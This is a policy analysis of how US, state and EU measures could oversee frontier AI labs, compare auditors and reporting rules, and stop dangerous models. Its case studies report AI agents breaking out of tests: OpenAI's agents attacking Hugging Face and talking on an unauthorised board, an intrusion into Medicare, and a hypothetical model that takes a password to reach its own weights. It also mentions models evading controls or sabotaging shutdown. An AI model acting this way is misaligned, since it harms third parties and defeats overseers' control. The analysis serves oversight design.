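The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law provides $20 million, though he told a House hearing in July that it probably needed closer to $100 million.

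Neither CAISI nor the British institute can force a lab to hand over a model or to act on what testers find, but the British institute seems to have more influence. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. This comparison may understate CAISI's influence, because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and its findings may not appear in public documents.

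CAISI has also lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reports. By November the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, to match the president's preferred term "super intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

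Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention. But if testers report to political staff and cannot publish, nobody outside can check whether officials have followed their advice. The restriction on Claude Fable 5 is an example. CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Transformer and De Mooy describe the restriction as an export-control order, a legal basis that The Cairo Review could not establish while the restriction was in force. De Mooy says it lasted nineteen days.

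### Models that stay inside the lab

The 30 days of access under the June order come before a release, so a lab has no deadline for showing the government a model it never releases. Such a model can still escape from a test or be stolen.

*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes a quarterly survey of the labs under the Defense Production Act. The labs would describe their most capable models, including those used only internally, and the government could keep the answers confidential. California's law more narrowly requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In both cases the overseer relies on what the company chooses to report, although California can fine a developer for materially false statements about these risks.

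An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. The evaluator could notice things that nobody thought to report, such as staff relying on an untested model or a manager ignoring a warning. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI.

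METR's study of Anthropic suggests how useful such access could be, although the company's redactions limited what outsiders could learn. Evaluators who need the lab's permission to return may also soften their criticism. A law could reduce both problems by guaranteeing access and letting evaluators send their findings to a regulator without the lab's approval.

Employees can report what others have missed or kept quiet about. The staff who told Mills about powerful unreleased models gave the public information that no law required the companies to publish. But each employee sees only part of a lab and may be mistaken, and those who speak out can lose their job, their shares or, for some foreigners, their right to stay in the country. California law protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous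 internal channel for reporting concerns. An engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

### The security of the weights

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab can honestly report that it knows of no theft even after its best model has been stolen. Outside specialists can give better evidence of the lab's security by trying to break in. Intelligence agencies may also learn that a foreign government has a copy, though they might not tell the lab for fear of exposing their source.

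Researchers at RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries get companies to follow security standards, as a guide for frontier labs. Inspectors in these industries can check whether a company follows the rules, but a lab could pass such an inspection and still be unable to stop an attack by a determined state, because rules tend to cover known attacks. The inspection report would also be valuable to a spy, so although an overseer needs the details, the public probably needs only the level of protection each lab has reached. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection.

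### Auditors chosen and paid by the lab

The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, relies heavily on audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses these safeguards, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord is one page long and voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

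CNA (2026) reported that officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its external auditor and announced a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet. The companies may therefore hire their auditors before the standards exist and before the committees meant to supervise the audits have met, which would leave managers to choose the people who check their work.

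An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, since it might lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's debts.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. They assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories they audited also began to pollute less.

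AI labs could likewise pay into a fund from which a regulator hired their auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a frontier model, many of their staff have worked at a lab or hope to, and there is no agreed equivalent of a pollution reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The paper says the proposal reads as a list of duties, but the evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on prerequisites that are not yet in place.

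California addressed part of the problem in October 2026 with laws that, according to Crowell & Moring, create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could keep out incompetent auditors, but the conflict of interest remains if the lab still picks and pays its auditor.

### Reporting incidents

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But they had no new rule to enforce this, and the first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss one. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted in early October that nothing published gave the group a role in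 enforcing the accord.

The group's first case involved Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the government told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He rejected the idea that a developer could escape responsibility because its agents had acted on their own.

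The task force has 120 days to report to the president, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027 if the count starts at the October meeting. Its charter covers whether labs should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, will build the system that receives the reports, and labs may be reluctant to admit failures to him. American aviation avoids a similar problem by having NASA, which does not punish pilots, collect their confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. AI labs could likewise report near misses in confidence to a body that does not punish them, with a separate compulsory channel for serious incidents.

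A reporting duty also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. California's law covers a short list of "critical safety incidents":

- stolen or altered weights, or a loss of control over a model, that lead to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

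A lab must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions and allows 72 hours. High thresholds keep officials from receiving too many trivial reports, but they also exclude most of the warnings that come before a disaster.

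### The measures compared

| Measure | Duty | Coverage | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Up to 30 days' government access before release to trusted partners | Models above a classified cyber threshold, if the developer agrees | None | Signed 2 June 2026, details finalised in August |
| White House accord | Internal controls and checks, external auditor, board committee | Six companies | None | Signed 29 September 2026, first deadlines 31 December and 31 January |
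| Super Intelligence Force | Prompt incident reports | AI companies | Political pressure, with a legal duty under study | October 2026, report due by about 12 February 2027 |
| California | Safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
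| Illinois | Safety audits | AI developers | State law | Enacted by October 2026 |
| New York | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027, registration from November 2026 |

The federal measures deal with the most sensitive information but have no legal force, and the states, whose measures are legally binding, have much less technical expertise. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a lab with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, so its main effect may be the embarrassment of a public case. None of these measures requires labs to give an overseer a continuing view of their internal models.

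### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it told the public the next day. So for a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face knew about the damage, but the records that could explain it were at OpenAI, which had not yet connected the attack to its agents.

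The June order would not have helped much, because the agents were in an internal test and no release was imminent. Earlier government testing might have shown that the model was good at hacking, but not that OpenAI's test environment would fail to contain it.

Faster reporting rules would not have changed the outcome either. Counting from OpenAI's discovery of the attack on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the attack before both. The law also probably did not apply, since nobody died or was hurt. The provision on models that deceive their developer comes closest to applying, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk this showed.

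The accord's internal controls address the problem more directly, because one of their purposes is to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. An effective alarm could have let OpenAI halt the test on the first day, but it would have had to be automatic, because the agents produced too much for a person to read in time. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 580 hours. An embedded evaluator would therefore have been more useful before the attack, testing the isolation and the alarms, than during it.

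Better communication between companies could also have saved some time. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. If the government's reporting system let a victim send technical details of an attack to every frontier lab, each lab could check its own records within hours. Michael's system could do this only if labs had to answer.

### The Medicare intrusion

The second case involved OpenAI and a June 2026 intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of the intrusion in August, at least a month after it happened, and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

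A 72-hour rule like New York's would have shortened the second delay. Even if OpenAI had learned of the intrusion on 31 August, it would have had to report it by 3 September, a week earlier than it did. California's 15-day limit would have helped only if the company had found out before 26 August. But New York's law was not yet in force, and an intrusion that caused no death, injury or enormous financial loss would probably fall outside both states' definitions of a reportable incident.

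The reports would also have gone to state officials in California or New York. Australia needed the information most, because it had to find out what the intruder had reached and close the security gap, but neither state's law requires a lab to notify a foreign government whose systems its AI has entered. The Super Intelligence Force warned about late notification a month after OpenAI's report. It demanded that companies report to Washington, so even an earlier warning would not have called for them to notify Australia.

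A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first delay, because a lab cannot report what it has not discovered. A duty to monitor agents' activity and keep records that investigators can search might have brought the discovery forward to June. The companies promised this kind of monitoring in the accord, but only after both incidents, and they will write the minimum standards themselves. A reporting law would work in a case like this only if the time limit ran from when a competent developer should have noticed the intrusion, and if the lab had to tell the victim as well as the regulator.

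## What power to stop a lab should look like and who should check it

An overseer that finds a dangerous model needs a lawful way to stop it. When US officials made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no law written for this purpose. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration "fumbling toward" ever more drastic uses of state power without a coherent strategy. Lawmakers and companies have since proposed more orderly powers, but they disagree about how much evidence officials should need, whether officials can act before a model's release, and who can overrule them.

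### Licences and emergency orders

Under *licensing*, a company may not release a model until a regulator approves it, and the company has to show that the model is safe enough. With an *emergency order*, the company may release its model until officials find evidence of danger, and the officials have to justify stopping it. Licensing tends to delay harmless models, while emergency orders tend to come too late to stop dangerous ones.

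The choice depends partly on whether a release can be reversed. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer within hours. Once a lab publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the argument for approval before release is much stronger for open-weight models. A release licence would not cover a model that stays inside the lab. Regulators could license training runs instead, but the model would not exist yet, so they could check little more than the lab's security and testing plans.

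How sure officials should be also depends on what the order would cost. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $2.6 billion every two weeks. If that roughly measures the cost of shutting down all its models for two weeks, the order is worthwhile when it removes more than a 0.026% chance (about one in 3,800) of a $10 trillion accident. It would not be worthwhile for a $1 billion accident, even if the accident were otherwise certain to happen. But if isolating one internal model cost $20 million, removing a 2% chance of the $1 billion accident would be enough to justify it. A good law would therefore allow mild orders on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before officials could shut down a lab's products.

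### The EU's powers

The European Union already has a stop power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union, the Commission can request that the company add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

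The EU AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP carry systemic risk, which brings them under its strictest duties. It does not require the Commission to predict a particular number of deaths or amount of damage. The procedure can be slow, because the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a model used only inside a Californian lab would probably be out of the Commission's reach.

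### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework from that month would have applied to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the framework to aircraft regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

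The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in the autumn is narrower. It covers developers above the same compute threshold that also meet a revenue or spending test. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a Politico report, says the government could stop a model only when the danger was both imminent and foreseeable. The model would have to threaten to kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it.

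An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than a rival bill in the House. A model could fail a safety test without putting anyone in imminent danger, and the blocking power in Amodei's November essay would not depend on such danger.

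That rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its threshold of harm is almost the same as Anthropic's, but it lets the commerce secretary act without a judge. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the lab receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The lab has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Orders can cover training, internal use or release, and they also apply to models that the lab later builds from the restricted one.

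The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bipartisan bill from the same week, would give the power to the secretary of homeland security. Large developers would have to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. The secretary could order a shutdown, or something milder, after an incident that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in economic damage. Some incidents would count even if they did no harm, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The lab could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no standard of proof.

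OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make testing compulsory but would not give the government power to stop a lab. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to go ahead and would publish its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time.

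Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its main safety measures were published plans, incident reports and outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft.

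A 2025 Senate bill comes closer to licensing. It would require developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), deploying a model without complying would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

| Design | What allows a stop | Stage | Who decides | Who can overrule it |
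|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious concern about systemic risk, or a breach of the rules | On the EU market | European Commission | EU courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Higher courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Nearly the same risk | Training, internal use or release | Commerce secretary | Federal courts in Washington, after a final order |
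| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident, in some cases without harm | Mainly models in operation | Homeland security secretary | D.C. Circuit |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | Testing before release | Developer | Nobody |

### A model that exceeds its access

Suppose engineers at a lab use an unreleased model to repair software and give it access to only one set of files. They later see in the logs that it found a colleague's password and used it to open the files containing its own weights. It copied nothing and harmed nobody, but the engineers cannot explain why it did this. Could the government order the lab to isolate the model while someone finds out why?

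The European Commission probably could not order the lab to stop, because the model is not on the market. OpenAI's blueprint does not provide for such an order. Its incident reports cover only deployed models, although periodic outside assessments might eventually reveal the episode. The draft Great American AI Act would at most require the lab to report it.

Anthropic's draft lists evasion of a developer's controls as a source of danger. But officials would have to persuade a judge that the model was about to kill or injure dozens of people or cause enormous damage, and one stolen password would hardly show that. The FRONTIER Act would probably require the lab to report the episode, since loss of control counts as a critical incident even without harm. But the secretary's power to issue an order has the same high threshold, so Commerce would know about the problem and could only wait. If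 the model then began attacking hospitals, the secretary could stop it immediately, whereas under Anthropic's draft officials would first have to persuade a judge.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. But it applies only to companies that make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so the lab could argue that an unreleased model isn't covered. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI might have argued that the bill didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

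None of these designs clearly provides the modest order needed in this case. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. One way to do this would be an isolation order. The lab would have to cut off the model's access for perhaps a week, keep the logs and admit an inspector during that time. Evidence that the model had exceeded its permissions would be enough to impose the order. The lab would then have to explain what had happened, because it holds the records. Officials would need stronger evidence and a judge's approval for a longer order.

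### Nuclear plants, banks and Boeing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down at once. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the owner objected and the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid.

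The commission's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay. He also found that the commission seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although its rules allowed it to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would write a similarly demanding standard into law. Regulators hesitated at Davis-Besse under a lower standard and with a well-understood technology, so they would probably hesitate more over an AI model.

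Bank regulators have a more graduated system. Examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks and can order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices long before it nears failure. Since 1991 the law has also required stronger measures as a bank's capital falls, and a bank whose tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets normally faces closure within 90 days. These fixed steps make it harder for a regulator to keep delaying. AI has no agreed measure like a capital ratio, but for some purposes regulators could use the permissions a lab gives its models, since logs can show whether a model exceeded them.

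Inspectors inside a company are not enough if nobody acts on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023.

Aircraft makers face both licensing and emergency orders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground it afterwards. The agency delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing played down a new flight-control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the system, but it let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done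 so.

So the FAA had all the powers that AI reformers are asking for, but failed to use them in time, partly because it relied on Boeing's account of the aircraft. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and barred companies from interfering with their work. AI evaluators paid by the labs would be in a similar position to those employees. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the government revoke the licence of any evaluator that lost its independence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government staff might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

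### Political misuse

An official with the power to stop dangerous models could also use that power against a company that has annoyed the president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a real concern. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the Trump administration's control over when to use the switch "the catch" in the AI Kill Switch Act.

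The FRONTIER Act has several protections against abuse. The secretary would have to give written reasons, publish final orders and tell Congress about every order within three days. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. However, an official could get round this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to the model or a risk to military supplies. The secretary could also overrule the department's under secretary for AI security.

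The longest gap in the Act's protections is the wait for court review. Judges could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one. An order that stopped all of Anthropic's models for 45 days would cost the company about $8 billion in revenue at its recent rate, and the secretary could let the order lapse without defending it in court.

Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within about a day, but only if officials have their evidence ready, and AI agents can do a lot of damage in a day. A better arrangement would let the secretary act immediately with the written agreement of an independent technical body. The order would then lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days.

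### The case against government control

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes all of this in principle. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition is how societies discover which technologies and companies work, and that under government control officials would choose which firms deserve support and which uses are socially desirable. He also sees government control as a danger to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to every industry.

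Thierer argues mainly against public ownership, and his argument is strongest there. An emergency power does not require officials to pick winners. But the FRONTIER Act would also make evaluators judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so somebody would have to decide what the model is good for. Thierer's case for general laws is weaker against the largest dangers, because those laws mostly punish harm after it has happened, and no company could pay for a $10 trillion accident.

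Another objection is that the leading labs will use the rules to protect themselves. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. It can produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups approaching the frontier. The FRONTIER Act addresses this fairly well because its continuous outside assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An emergency power also burdens a start-up only if officials use it.

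Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to stop Anthropic's own models, and would replace some state laws that the company must now obey. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had said in June that any override of state laws should be narrow and depend on a strong federal law. The FRONTIER Act also contains a less obvious concession, which is that officials could raise its compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but could not lower it as algorithms improve.

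If Congress overrode California's rules before federal evaluators had working tests, the labs would be subject to neither system for a while. The government could avoid this gap by keeping state rules in force until the federal ones were operating.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) counted 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about five Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need about 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House.

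Opinions differ on what will follow. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act an advantage in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair its commerce committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. There is some Republican interest too. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

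The elections also made a compromise harder. Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act offer companies a single national standard in return for federal oversight. Most Democratic proposals would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, which would give companies and many Republicans less reason to agree.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped to combine his bills for a House vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. In the meantime, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon executives and demand documents without the president's consent.

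Until January 2029, President Trump's cabinet would hold any new power to stop a lab. Democrats who object to how his administration treated Anthropic may not want to give it another power unless the law also limits the ones it has been improvising. The FRONTIER Act would partly do that, but Trump would have to sign a law that restricts his own authority.
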